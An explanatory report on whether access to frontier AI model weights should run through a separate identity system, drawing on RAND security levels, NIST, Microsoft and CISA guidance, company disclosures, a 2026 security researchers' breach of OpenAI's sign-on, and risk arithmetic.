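# Separate identity systems for access to frontier AI model weights

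## How corporate sign-on works and what separating it would mean

The weights of an AI model are numbers set during training, and they contain all of the model's capabilities. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organization, compared the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with the less than half a cent it costs to produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words) once someone has a trained model. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, take up terabytes of storage.

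Companies usually control access to model weights the way they control access to email or payroll. Each employee has one account with a central service, the identity provider, which confirms the employee's identity to every other system. Engineers call this single sign-on (SSO). It lets a company enforce strong login rules and close the accounts of departing employees in one place. But whoever controls the identity provider can, in principle, get into every system that relies on it.

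This raises the question of whether the weights should have their own identity system. A company could instead harden its existing system, separate the two only partly, or leave sign-on as it is and require several people, checked by different systems, to approve each sensitive action. Any of these choices has to cover the whole weight environment, meaning the servers, storage and software through which anyone can read, run or change the weights. RAND counts five settings where a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public interface through which customers send requests, and copies running at another organization's site.

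### One login, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to run an experiment on a model. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), break this kind of login into six steps. With a weight environment at the far end, they run like this:

1. The researcher's browser asks the weight environment for access.
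2. The weight environment redirects the browser to the corporate identity provider.
3. The identity provider looks up the login rules for that resource and asks the researcher to log in.
4. The researcher logs in, say with a password and a hardware security key, and the identity provider issues a signed token.
5. The browser passes the token to the weight environment, which verifies the signature and checks what this person may do.
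6. The weight environment opens a session.

Step 4 is authentication, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as proving possession and control of the authenticators (passwords, devices) bound to an account. Step 5 includes authorization, the decision to grant access. The weight environment receives only the token, not the password or hardware key. The token states who logged in, which identity provider issued it, which system it is meant for and how long it stays valid.

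The statement is believable because it is signed. In the usual design, the identity provider holds a private signing key, and the weight environment holds the matching public verification key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Accepting logins confirmed by another system in this way is called federation. It began as a way to connect separate organizations, but companies also use it internally to manage accounts centrally.

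The identity provider draws on a directory, the database of accounts, groups and permissions. Permissions can be stored there or in the weight environment, and this choice determines whether the corporate directory controls who can access the weights. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* describes a receiving system that keeps its own record of each user, including their access rights, and can close that record whatever the identity provider does. The same rules also let the token carry attributes, such as a person's team or role, and the receiving system often derives access rights from them.

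The weight environment also needs a way to confirm that it has the right verification key. It can accept a certificate, which is a signed document that ties a key to a name. It then checks who signed the certificate, who certified that signer, and so on, until it reaches a key or authority that it accepts without further proof, called the trust root. The authorities, procedures and certificates together make up a public key infrastructure (PKI). Many systems take a shortcut and download the current verification key from a web address that the identity provider controls. An intruder who can change what that address serves can substitute their own key, so the address is also part of the trust root.

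A system that receives a signed token can validate it without contacting the identity provider, which makes the design fast and easy to scale. It also limits revocation, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out, because closing an account at the provider does not by itself cancel a token already issued.

### Who can grant access

The weight environment's only evidence that a login took place is the token's signature, so anyone who can use the signing key can produce a token for any employee, even one who has not logged in. The attackers in the SolarWinds breach, discovered in December 2020, used this method. They got in through malware in a supplier's software, took over administrator accounts on their victims' sign-on servers and obtained the signing certificates. They then forged assertions (signed login statements of the same kind as tokens) that the victims' other systems accepted. Multifactor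 authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, did not stop them because the forged assertions bypassed the login step where that proof is checked.

For federal systems in the highest impact category, Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. This makes the key very hard to copy, but it helps less against an intruder who already controls the identity provider and can request signatures from the device.

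Directory administrators can give someone access without forging a token. An administrator here is anyone whose account can change other accounts, permissions or settings. Where the weight environment takes its permissions from directory groups, an administrator can add a person to the right group, and that person then receives a genuine token. Help desk staff who reset credentials have a similar power. If a caller persuades them that they are speaking to the researcher and that the hardware key is lost, they will register a new key, and the caller can sign in as the researcher through the normal process.

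After step 6, the session is on the researcher's laptop, where malware can use it or copy the token. Many tokens are what NIST calls bearer assertions, which whoever holds them can present as proof of identity without anything else. NIST's list of threats to federated logins includes a compromised browser that passes an assertion to an attacker, who uses it elsewhere. A hardware key does not prevent this, because the real researcher has already logged in. Administrators of the software that manages company laptops can do the same damage, since they can install programs on every laptop.

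Training jobs and the servers that answer customers' requests also need to read the weights, and they do so under their own accounts, with no person present to touch a hardware key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that making such an account log in again is not always workable, so the system has to use context to check that its token is still valid, such as whether the request comes from a registered machine on an approved network. If a plan separates the researchers' accounts but leaves the machine accounts in the corporate directory, someone who compromises that directory could still use a machine account to reach the weights.

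The weight environment also has administrators, who can change its permissions and the list of keys it accepts. If they sign in through the corporate identity provider, anyone who controls that provider can also control the weight environment, however carefully the company has separated the ordinary users. Separation therefore has to cover the whole identity plane: the identity provider, directory, credentials, administrators and recovery procedures.

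### A ladder of separation

Separation comes in degrees, and the weakest form keeps the researcher's ordinary account but tightens the rules around it. For example, the weight environment might require a fresh login with a hardware security key from a company-managed laptop. This stops an attacker who has only a stolen password, but not one who can forge a token, edit a directory group, obtain a help-desk reset or run malware on the laptop.

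A company can strengthen this arrangement by using a separate key to sign logins to the weights. NIST's federation rules allow an identity provider to use one set of keys for ordinary logins and a separately managed set, stored in a more secure container, for logins at the highest assurance level. Someone who stole an ordinary key could not then forge a login to the weights, provided that the weight environment rejects tokens signed with that key. The identity provider's administrators would still control both sets of keys.

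The next step up is to give the researcher a second account in the same directory. They read email with the first account and work with weights using the second, which has no mailbox and works only from a locked-down machine. Malware that arrives by email then lands in a session with no rights over the weights. But the same directory administrators control both accounts and can reset the second or give the first more rights, and a stolen signing key can forge tokens for either. People also weaken the separation, for instance by using the same password for both accounts. NIST's catalog of security controls has an entry on the risk from individuals with accounts on multiple systems. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)*, a page from the US program that sets security requirements for the government's cloud services, lists that entry only in the Class D baseline.

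The next level of separation is a separate tenant or forest that trusts the corporate one. A tenant is one customer's instance of a cloud identity service. A forest is the outermost security boundary in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software, and holds one or more domains of accounts and machines. The weights could have their own tenant, with separate administrators and permissions, while researchers keep signing in with their corporate accounts. A corporate directory administrator could then no longer add a new name to the permissions, but could still impersonate a researcher who already has access by resetting that researcher's login. Someone who stole the corporate signing key could do the same without a reset. If the weight tenant reads its permissions from incoming tokens, whoever controls the corporate directory still controls access, and the new tenant adds little protection.

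NIST describes a way for the weight environment to keep trusting corporate sign-on with less risk. In addition to the corporate token, the environment can require a hardware key that it has registered itself, which NIST calls a bound authenticator. Neither a forged token nor a stolen key is then enough on its own. However, NIST permits users to register their own key at first login, when the corporate token is the only proof of their identity. An attacker who forged a token for an unused account could therefore register a key before the account's owner did. The weight environment's administrators can prevent this by checking each user's identity independently and handing out the keys in person. NIST also allows this method, as well as delivery to a verified address.

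A company can also remove all trust between the two identity systems but keep some shared support services. Say it buys a second subscription from the same identity vendor, gives researchers new accounts and new hardware keys, and configures no link between the two systems. The weight environment now rejects corporate tokens, forged or genuine, and corporate directory administrators have no privileges there. But one help desk replaces lost keys for both systems, and one management tool installs software on every laptop. An attacker who deceives the help desk gets a working key to the weight environment. An attacker who controls the management tool can run programs on the laptop where the researcher is logged in. Routes like these, which let someone who controls one system control another, are called control paths. A diagram of the two identity providers would not show them.

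The shared vendor creates a different weakness, the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two safeguards meant to be independent. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a case in which foreign attackers stole a cloud vendor's signing key. The key should have been valid only for tokens from the vendor's commercial environments, but because of faulty validation it also worked for enterprise and government systems. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. Customers could not have prevented this by keeping their own accounts further apart, because in a typical software service the vendor issues and signs the tokens.

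In the most complete form of separation, the weights have their own trust root, staff, devices and account recovery. The company might generate the root key on hardware that has never been connected to the corporate network and have a small team issue credentials face to face, for use on dedicated laptops. A researcher who loses a credential goes back to that team in person. NIST's catalog includes in-person issuance before a named registration authority as an option, though none of FedRAMP's baselines requires it.

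With all this in place, an attacker who takes over a corporate account, directory, help desk or signing key can no longer use it to log in to the weight environment. Some corporate compromises can still reach the weights by other means. Researchers write code on corporate machines, and if that code later runs inside the weight environment, so does anything an intruder has hidden in it. A personnel database that automatically opens weight accounts for new hires would give the corporate side back some control over who gets access. Bribery and extortion, which RAND lists among the ways to steal weights, also remain possible because the same researchers have accounts in both systems.

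### RAND's five security levels

How much of this is worth doing depends on the attacker. RAND's report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts, sorts protection for weights into five levels by which attackers a system can likely keep out. The scale is now a common reference point, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts it to the research know-how behind the models.

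| Level | Attacks the system can likely stop | Who carries them out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
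| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies, and top states able to run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions (a plausible claim, in RAND's wording, where the lower levels have a likelihood) | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

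RAND lists single sign-on and multifactor authentication among its measures for SL1, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND therefore treats single sign-on as part of ordinary good practice. A well-run corporate sign-on system with hardware keys is probably enough identity protection against the attackers that SL1 and SL2 are meant to stop, who mostly look for weak passwords and unpatched software. SL3 adds protection against insiders, and a second identity provider does little to stop an employee who has a legitimate account on it. RAND's main remedies for insiders are to let fewer people near the weights, to give them only narrow interfaces that make copying hard, and to require more than one person's approval for sensitive actions.

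The question becomes pressing at SL4, where RAND expects attackers to have many zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. At this level, RAND also stops accepting assurances that rest on software or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points. A corporate identity provider is a large piece of software that every employee's device must be able to reach. On RAND's premises, a company aiming for SL4 should plan for an intruder who already controls the identity provider, and RAND's demand for several independent security layers supports the same conclusion. At lower security levels, such an intruder can log in to the weights.

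At SL5, network isolation would already require most of the separation between identity systems. RAND calls for keeping the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world, and a corporate sign-on service cannot authenticate users on a network it cannot reach. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet attainable.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most disputed measures were those that would substantially reduce productivity and collaboration.

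## The case for one well-defended sign-on system

A company that worries about the security of its weights can put its effort into the sign-on system it already has. The argument for this is that a second system would add to the company's attack surface, the places where an intruder can try to get in. An identity system already has a large attack surface, which includes login pages, signing keys, administrator accounts, recovery procedures, connections to other software and the servers underneath. A second system duplicates all of it, and someone has to patch, configure and watch both copies. RAND justifies its SL1 item on single sign-on by arguing that fewer distinct ways to authenticate mean fewer surfaces to attack.

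Routine work is also easier to get right with one system. A second system adds accounts that someone may forget to close when an employee leaves. One system also gives investigators a single log to search when something looks wrong. If an intruder steals a researcher's session, reads their email, and then tries to open the weight storage, these events appear in that log under one name. With two systems and two account names, someone has to combine the records to see the pattern.

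A team that runs sign-on for thousands of employees also gets much more practice than one that looks after fifty researchers' accounts. It deals with lost keys and odd login attempts every day, and it learns to recognize normal activity. Microsoft's *Privileged access* extends this argument to cloud identity services, which full-time specialists maintain for thousands of customers, with tools that draw on more than eight trillion security signals a day. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells such a service, but few AI companies could match those resources.

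RAND advises organizations that invest in security at around SL1 or SL2 to use standard authentication products unmodified, because home-made ones are more likely to add new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones. From SL3 upward, it thinks more in-house work is worthwhile if it builds on well-established infrastructure. The advice therefore favors a single standard system most clearly for smaller companies. However, RAND is mainly warning against writing one's own identity software, and a company can build a second identity system from standard products.

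A weakness of the attack-surface argument is that it covers every way into the company, not just the ways into the weights. If the weight environment accepts logins only from a second identity system, there is still only one way to log in to the weights. That system can be small, with a few dozen accounts and no link to email. The company's total attack surface grows, but the part that exposes the weights may shrink. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the company can run the smaller system.

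### What hardening involves

Serious proposals for a single sign-on system involve hardening the existing corporate one. This means making several changes at once, the most familiar of which is replacing passwords and text-message codes with hardware keys that resist phishing. When a researcher logs in, the key signs a challenge that includes the address of the site that asked for it. A fake login page has a different address, so the real site won't accept a signature collected there. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* mentions a phishing campaign aimed at the company's own employees. RAND requires hardware keys for sensitive interactions with weights at SL2 and above.

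The laptop also has to be trustworthy. On a managed device, the company decides which software can run and keeps it up to date. The sign-on system can refuse a login from any machine that fails its checks. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, personal devices must install security updates within seven days or lose access.

Short-lived privileges limit what an intruder can do with a stolen account. A researcher requests access to the weights for a particular task and loses it when the time runs out. An intruder who takes over the account outside that period has to request access, and someone may notice the request.

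Reauthentication applies the same idea to individual actions. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for a touch of the hardware key at every sensitive interaction, or whenever one occurs more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, after the last authentication. This makes a copied session token much less useful. The state of the device still matters a great deal, because malware on the researcher's own laptop can wait for the researcher to touch the key and act in the seconds that follow.

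Finally, administrators use dedicated workstations for administrative work and never read email or browse the web on them, so that malware arriving that way does not reach their sessions.

### Microsoft's privileged access strategy

Microsoft's current guidance on protecting powerful accounts combines these measures. In the typical session described in Microsoft's *Implement privileged access*, an administrator signs in from a hardened workstation with an account used only for administration. They then activate a role for a limited time, often with someone's approval, open a specific management tool and carry out the task. The sign-on system checks the account, the device and the circumstances of the session, and logs what happens.

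The strategy therefore separates accounts and devices, as in the second-account step of the previous section's ladder, but keeps a single identity plane. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* lists "Prefer centralized, cloud-based control planes" among its design principles. Work can run on any machine, but access decisions are made in one place, so the same rules apply everywhere, logs are collected together and new protections reach every system quickly.

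This guidance replaced an older default, in which a company kept its directory administrators in a separate forest. The forest protected only administrators of on-premises Active Directory. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* lists three groups that the forest left out: global administrators of Entra ID (Microsoft's cloud identity service), business users with sensitive access, and ordinary employees.

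The difference matters to an AI company because most people who can read its weights are not directory administrators. Microsoft's *Securing privileged access* counts anyone with access to business-critical assets as a privileged user, which includes a researcher who works with frontier weights. The current strategy gives that researcher a protected account and a hardened device, whereas an administrator forest would have protected only the directory administrators and left the researcher on an ordinary laptop.

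### Identity in the Zero Trust Maturity Model

US government guidance also leans toward integration. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes how a federal agency can move in four stages toward zero trust, an approach in which no user or device gets access merely because it is on the internal network. One row covers identity stores, which correspond roughly to the directories described earlier. RAND ties its own levels to the same stages, so the two scales line up:

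| Stage in CISA's model | What the agency does with its identity stores | RAND level that requires the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | "only uses self-managed, on-premises" stores | SL1 |
| Initial | Has self-managed and hosted stores "with minimal integration" | SL2 |
| Advanced | "begins to securely consolidate and integrate some self-managed and hosted identity stores" | SL3 |
| Optimal | "securely integrates their identity stores across all partners and environments as appropriate" | SL4 |

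CISA's stated reason for integrating identity stores is to give an agency a better view of its identities and what each one is authorized to do. In the access row, an agency progresses from permanent permissions with periodic review to automated permissions that cover one task and then expire. In the authentication row, it ends up validating identity continuously, rather than only at login, with phishing-resistant methods. A separate White House memorandum requires federal agencies to use centralized identity management for their users, as Microsoft notes in a guide that recommends its own Entra ID for the purpose.

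This supports a single system, but the words "as appropriate" weaken that support. An agency could integrate its identity systems without merging them, and could reasonably keep its most sensitive environment separate. RAND's SL4 requires both integration and isolation, since it combines the Optimal stage with isolated weight storage and four independent security layers. These demands are in tension, but they are compatible if the integration runs one way. A separate weight system could send its account list and login records to the central security team while rejecting every corporate token. This would also address much of the concern about split logs, because investigators would have the records they need in one place without a shared login.

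CISA wrote the model as a general guide for federal agencies, not a strict set of requirements. It doesn't cover an organization that holds one asset far more valuable than everything else it has.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company built the identity system for its research environment on Entra ID, which assessed the risk of each new session and flagged unusual logins. Opening the storage that held model weights required authentication and authorization through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

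OpenAI handled requests for permission through an in-house service called AccessManager. Access to weight storage needed approval from more than one person and expired unless renewed. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest narrow roles to people who might otherwise ask for broad ones, and humans checked the result. The company allowed exceptions to its controls when research needed them, provided other safeguards compensated.

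This is recognizably the hardened design, run on a standard commercial identity service. But OpenAI did not disclose whether the research environment had its own Entra ID tenant or shared one with the rest of the company, so it is unclear whether a corporate directory administrator could have reached the weights.

Later material from OpenAI gives less detail. The company's security terms for business customers refer to "OpenAI's identity provider" in the singular and require multifactor authentication for it, but they concern the services that customers buy. The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind a widely used standard for physical security keys. Its *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key* (2026) reports that OpenAI protects its own staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys, a common brand of these keys.

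Job advertisements reveal more about OpenAI's plans. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, one team builds the access systems that protect model weights, customer data and critical systems across several clouds. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a role that includes making a single platform the "policy plane" for people, AI agents, running jobs and internal systems, and replacing broad permanent privileges with narrower ones. Both adverts are undated, and the second describes goals more than finished work. They suggest OpenAI favors central control, though a shared policy layer could still sit on top of separate tenants.

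OpenAI tightened security in its research environment again in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges and improved trust boundaries. It designed its new network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service could not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. These controls apply the reasoning behind separate identity systems to computing jobs, but OpenAI did not disclose in that paper how staff sign in.

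Anthropic's controls include single sign-on, hardware keys, session timeouts and access rules that take context into account, according to its May 2025 report on ASL-3, the third tier of its safety standards. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the permission then expires. Anthropic did not disclose which identity provider it uses, whether email and the weight environment share that provider, or how an employee replaces a lost key.

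Anthropic's measures are meant to defend against criminals, corporate spies, less privileged insiders and untargeted state campaigns. The company put state programs that specifically target it out of scope. Its public position is therefore consistent with RAND's scale. A hardened single system can be a sensible defense against attackers below SL4, and Anthropic did not claim that it would stop stronger ones.

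### Chance and reach

The main objection to relying on hardening is that it makes a takeover of the identity provider less likely but no less damaging. Microsoft warns in its own guidance that attackers who compromise the identity system can create or change privileged access and bypass device controls, access conditions and monitoring.

The company enforces most of its hardening through the identity system, which checks whether the laptop meets the rules, whether a temporary role is still active and whether the last login was recent enough. Someone who controls the system can turn off a rule or forge a token that satisfies it. Short-lived privileges and reauthentication reduce the reach of smaller compromises, such as a stolen laptop session, but they give little protection against an intruder who can change the rules.

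An attacker may not have to defeat the company's own defenses. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, an identity services vendor, which exposed 366 of its customer companies. The attackers got in through another firm that had access to Okta's systems. A customer could have been exposed even if it had issued hardware keys to every employee.

A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the yearly chance that an attacker takes over the corporate identity system. With one system, the chance that identity protection for the weights fails is also roughly *p*. With two, the weight system has a yearly chance *s* of being taken over directly, and a fraction *c* of corporate takeovers spread to it through a shared help desk or management tool. The risk is about *s* + *cp*, so separation lowers the risk only if *s* is smaller than (1 − *c*)*p*.

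In an invented example where *p* is 2 percent, *s* is 0.5 percent and a quarter of corporate takeovers spread, separation halves the risk to 1 percent. If a distracted team runs the second system, so that *s* is 1.5 percent, and half of the takeovers spread, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, which is worse than the 2 percent risk with one system. The case for a single system is strongest here, because money and attention spent on a second system could have lowered *p*, and companies can easily underestimate *c*. But hardening can lower *p* only so far, and *p* may stay uncomfortably high against SL4 attackers with a stock of unknown software flaws.

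A company can also limit the damage without a second identity system. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic aims for limits that make theft very difficult even for an attacker who has otherwise badly compromised its systems. In 2025, however, it called the controls preliminary and said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

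Such a limit works only if the attacker cannot raise it, and the engineers who set it may sign in through the corporate identity provider. So even a company that keeps one sign-on system for its researchers has good reason to give the few people who control its last safeguards a different way to log in.

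## The case for a separate authority over weight access

The argument for a separate authority starts from the risk that an intruder who controls the corporate identity provider could also switch off the controls around the weights. RAND's benchmark supports this argument by requiring two "independent security layers" at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND calls for independent layers of security because defenders should expect surprises. At SL3, it assumes that attackers have access or abilities the company did not foresee, perhaps because they work there or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. At SL4, it calls for four layers because attackers have many zero-days and other capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge. Such an attacker will get through some of the layers, so "independent" should mean that each layer still protects the weights after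 all the others have failed.

### Counting the layers

Suppose a company puts four controls around its weights. A network gateway admits only approved researchers, and a storage service checks permissions before it opens a file. A key service decrypts the weights for people with the right role. An approval tool requires a colleague's consent before anyone exports a copy.

All four layers will hinder a thief who has stolen one researcher's password. But if they all accept corporate tokens, they amount to a single layer against someone with the corporate signing key, who can pass the first three as the researcher and then approve the export as the colleague.

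RAND's benchmark implies that no more than one of the four layers can depend on the corporate identity provider. This doesn't require four identity systems, because the other layers could rely on something else, such as the hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data that RAND includes at SL4. That limit works the same way whoever has logged in, as long as nobody can change it remotely.

However, a layer only counts on the routes it blocks. RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. Guards at a data center, for example, do not stop a remote login. Against remote logins, a company has the data limit, the narrow interfaces that make copying hard, and the system that decides who may log in. At SL3, it could probably find its second layer without a second identity provider. Finding three more at SL4 is harder, and a separate authority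 over access is an obvious candidate. Such an authority can also refuse an intruder outright, whereas a data limit slows down both thieves and researchers.

SL4's zero trust requirement favors integrated identity stores over a separate authority, though one-way integration can reduce the conflict. RAND's benchmark also reduces it slightly by listing the zero trust requirement under the network and other "nonweight" assets, and isolated storage under the security of the weights. On that reading, a company could integrate the identity systems for its email, code and offices while keeping the one for the weights separate. But the two categories overlap, because people also reach the weight storage through the network.

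### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, practical for companies to build. By 2028 or 2029, it wants frontier AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, plans for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

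They put the development, training and internal use of protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. "Weight enclaves" within this network hold the systems that work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only tested code with a valid signature. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail", as an independent layer should.

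The draft has much less on identity. Its section on identification and authentication contains one control, which covers only the AI accelerators (the chips that train and run models) inside the enclaves. Each accelerator must prove its identity with a key rooted in its hardware, and accelerators must authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the computers that host them. The section does not specify an identity provider for staff or rule out sharing one with the corporate office.

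This gap is weak evidence for either side. Thiergart and colleagues limited the draft to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They expect SL5 to also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which could include rules for staff logins. The draft has changed little since March 2026. A web copy credited to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, lists an update on June 4, 2026 but is still version 0.1.

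Because of the air gap, the company needs an identity service inside the isolated network, but it could fill that service with accounts exported from the corporate directory and carried across on a disk. Any account an intruder had added to the directory would be copied too. Access to the weights would still depend on the corporate directory.

Thiergart and colleagues apply a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency to encrypted links between sites. Traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The same reasoning would favor two identity systems from different vendors, but the draft applies the rule only to the encryption devices. The draft also requires dual authorization for critical operations on protected models, but this helps only if an intruder cannot impersonate both approvers.

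### The Hacktron breach of OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI showed how far an intruder could get through one of OpenAI's login systems. Press reports disagree about the dates. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts the events in June, for example. The researchers' own post, by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), *Hacking OpenAI*, has a timeline in July with hours in UTC:

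1. On July 23, the researchers began to examine how Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum, handled uploaded images. They found a flaw in an image-processing library. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but the forum's software still contained the old version.
2. Between 05:00 and 06:00 on July 25, they gained administrative access to the forum.
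3. The forum let people log in through "Sign in with OpenAI". A misconfiguration in that sign-on system allowed the researchers to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts.
4. The accounts gave them access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee's Codex had a connection to GitHub, the service that hosted OpenAI's internal code.
5. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposal to change code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. They then stopped testing.

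They had first reported the problem to OpenAI that morning, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. It also revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI later paid a bounty of $6,500 for the flaw in its own sign-on system.

OpenAI's sign-on system linked its help forum to ChatGPT accounts, and an employee's Codex connection linked one of those accounts to the company's source code repository. Together, these links created a route from the forum to code it had no need to access. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays the researchers' view that the escalation was a fault in OpenAI's sign-on and not in Discourse. Any other service on the same login path could have served as the entry point. This is a good argument for keeping model weights off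 such a path, because every new service that joins it gives attackers another place to start.

The breach is weaker evidence about the staff login system. "Sign in with OpenAI" is also available to ordinary forum users. Deutscher reports that the same system manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems, but the researchers did not need that access. They reached the code through an existing connection, so the case shows a control path around the staff login more clearly than a takeover of it.

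They also did not show that they could reach model weights. They thought the accounts might give access to other connected services, such as Slack and email, but they demonstrated access only to GitHub. A pull request is only a proposal, so they did not show that they could get a change accepted into OpenAI's code. Trent adds that they proved their access without reading the source code.

If the weight environment had accepted only credentials issued by a separate authority, neither a hijacked ChatGPT account nor an agent acting for that account could have logged in to it. The researchers did not test whether ordinary accounts offered any route to the weights, so it is unclear how much this would have mattered.

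A separate authority over weight access would not have protected the repository. Deutscher cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". RAND explains in its 2026 work on algorithmic insights that a company cannot lock such knowledge away as it can the weights, because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Even a remark at a conference can leak it.

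Knowledge of training methods is also valuable. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who had only the methods would still need data and computers to train a model, but could skip years of research.

A company can reasonably protect its weights and its insights to different degrees. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. RAND's main remedy for insights is compartmentalization, dividing up information, staff and systems so that fewer people know the whole. Thiergart and colleagues go further and also count research and software that could help a rival as assets that SL5 has to protect. A company that follows them would have to put much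 of its research under the separate authority, and many more people would need accounts there.

If an intruder got malicious code accepted into the repository, a separate login would also not stop that code from later running inside the weight environment. The testing and signing rules for weight enclaves address this risk if the people who test and sign the code catch the change.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the technical work. One version had trouble producing a working attack on the forum software over several sessions, and a new version succeeded within hours of its release. Trent says the model usage for their wider campaign, which used flaws in the same image library against several companies, cost under $3,000. In 2024, RAND associated large stocks of unknown flaws with leading states. Finding and exploiting flaws has since become much cheaper, so a company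 that worries mainly about criminals now has more reason to plan for the failure of any single layer of security.

### Requiring one system, the other or both

The previous section calculated whether moving the weights to a second identity system would lower the risk. It did not consider granting access only if both systems agree.

Let *a* be the yearly chance that an attacker takes over the corporate system through a failure specific to it, and *b* the same chance for the separate system. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a common-cause failure that defeats both, such as a flaw at a shared vendor or a bribed administrator who controls both systems. For illustration, take *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.02, and treat the three events as independent.

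| What the weight environment accepts | Chance that an attacker gets past the login | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate sign-on only | 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) | 0.118 |
| The separate system instead | 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) | 0.069 |
| Both together | *q* + (1 − *q*)*ab* | 0.025 |
| Either one | 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 0.162 |

The numbers are invented, but the four results keep the same order whenever the separate system is harder to take over than the corporate one. In this example, replacing corporate sign-on with the separate system cuts the risk by about two-fifths. Requiring both cuts it by almost four-fifths, because an attacker has to take over each system unless a common-cause failure compromises both.

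The last row is worse than having no second system. A company can easily end up with this arrangement by accident. It might leave the old login working until everybody has moved to the new one, or keep an emergency ("break-glass") account that still signs in through the corporate provider. At SL5, RAND calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", with no alternative means of access and no system for retrieving keys. This rules out such ways in, but it also means that nobody can recover a lost key.

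When the company requires both systems, *q* accounts for most of the remaining risk. The chance of two separate takeovers in a year is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, while the chance of a common-cause failure is 0.02. Halving *b* would lower the total from 0.025 to about 0.022, while halving *q* would lower it to 0.015. Even if nobody could break into the separate system directly, a risk of 0.02 would remain. The company therefore gains more by removing what the two systems share than by strengthening either one.

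The same arithmetic applies to RAND's layers. Four layers that each fail one year in ten, independently, would all fail together once in 10,000 years. If a single event with a yearly chance of 0.02 can defeat all four, the yearly risk of total failure is slightly over 0.02, and increasing the number of layers to eight barely changes it.

A company aiming for SL4 should plan for an intruder who already controls the corporate identity provider, which means setting *a* to 1. The risk with both systems required is then 0.069, the same as for the separate system alone. The case for a separate authority is strongest under this assumption, because the risk depends only on *b* and *q*.

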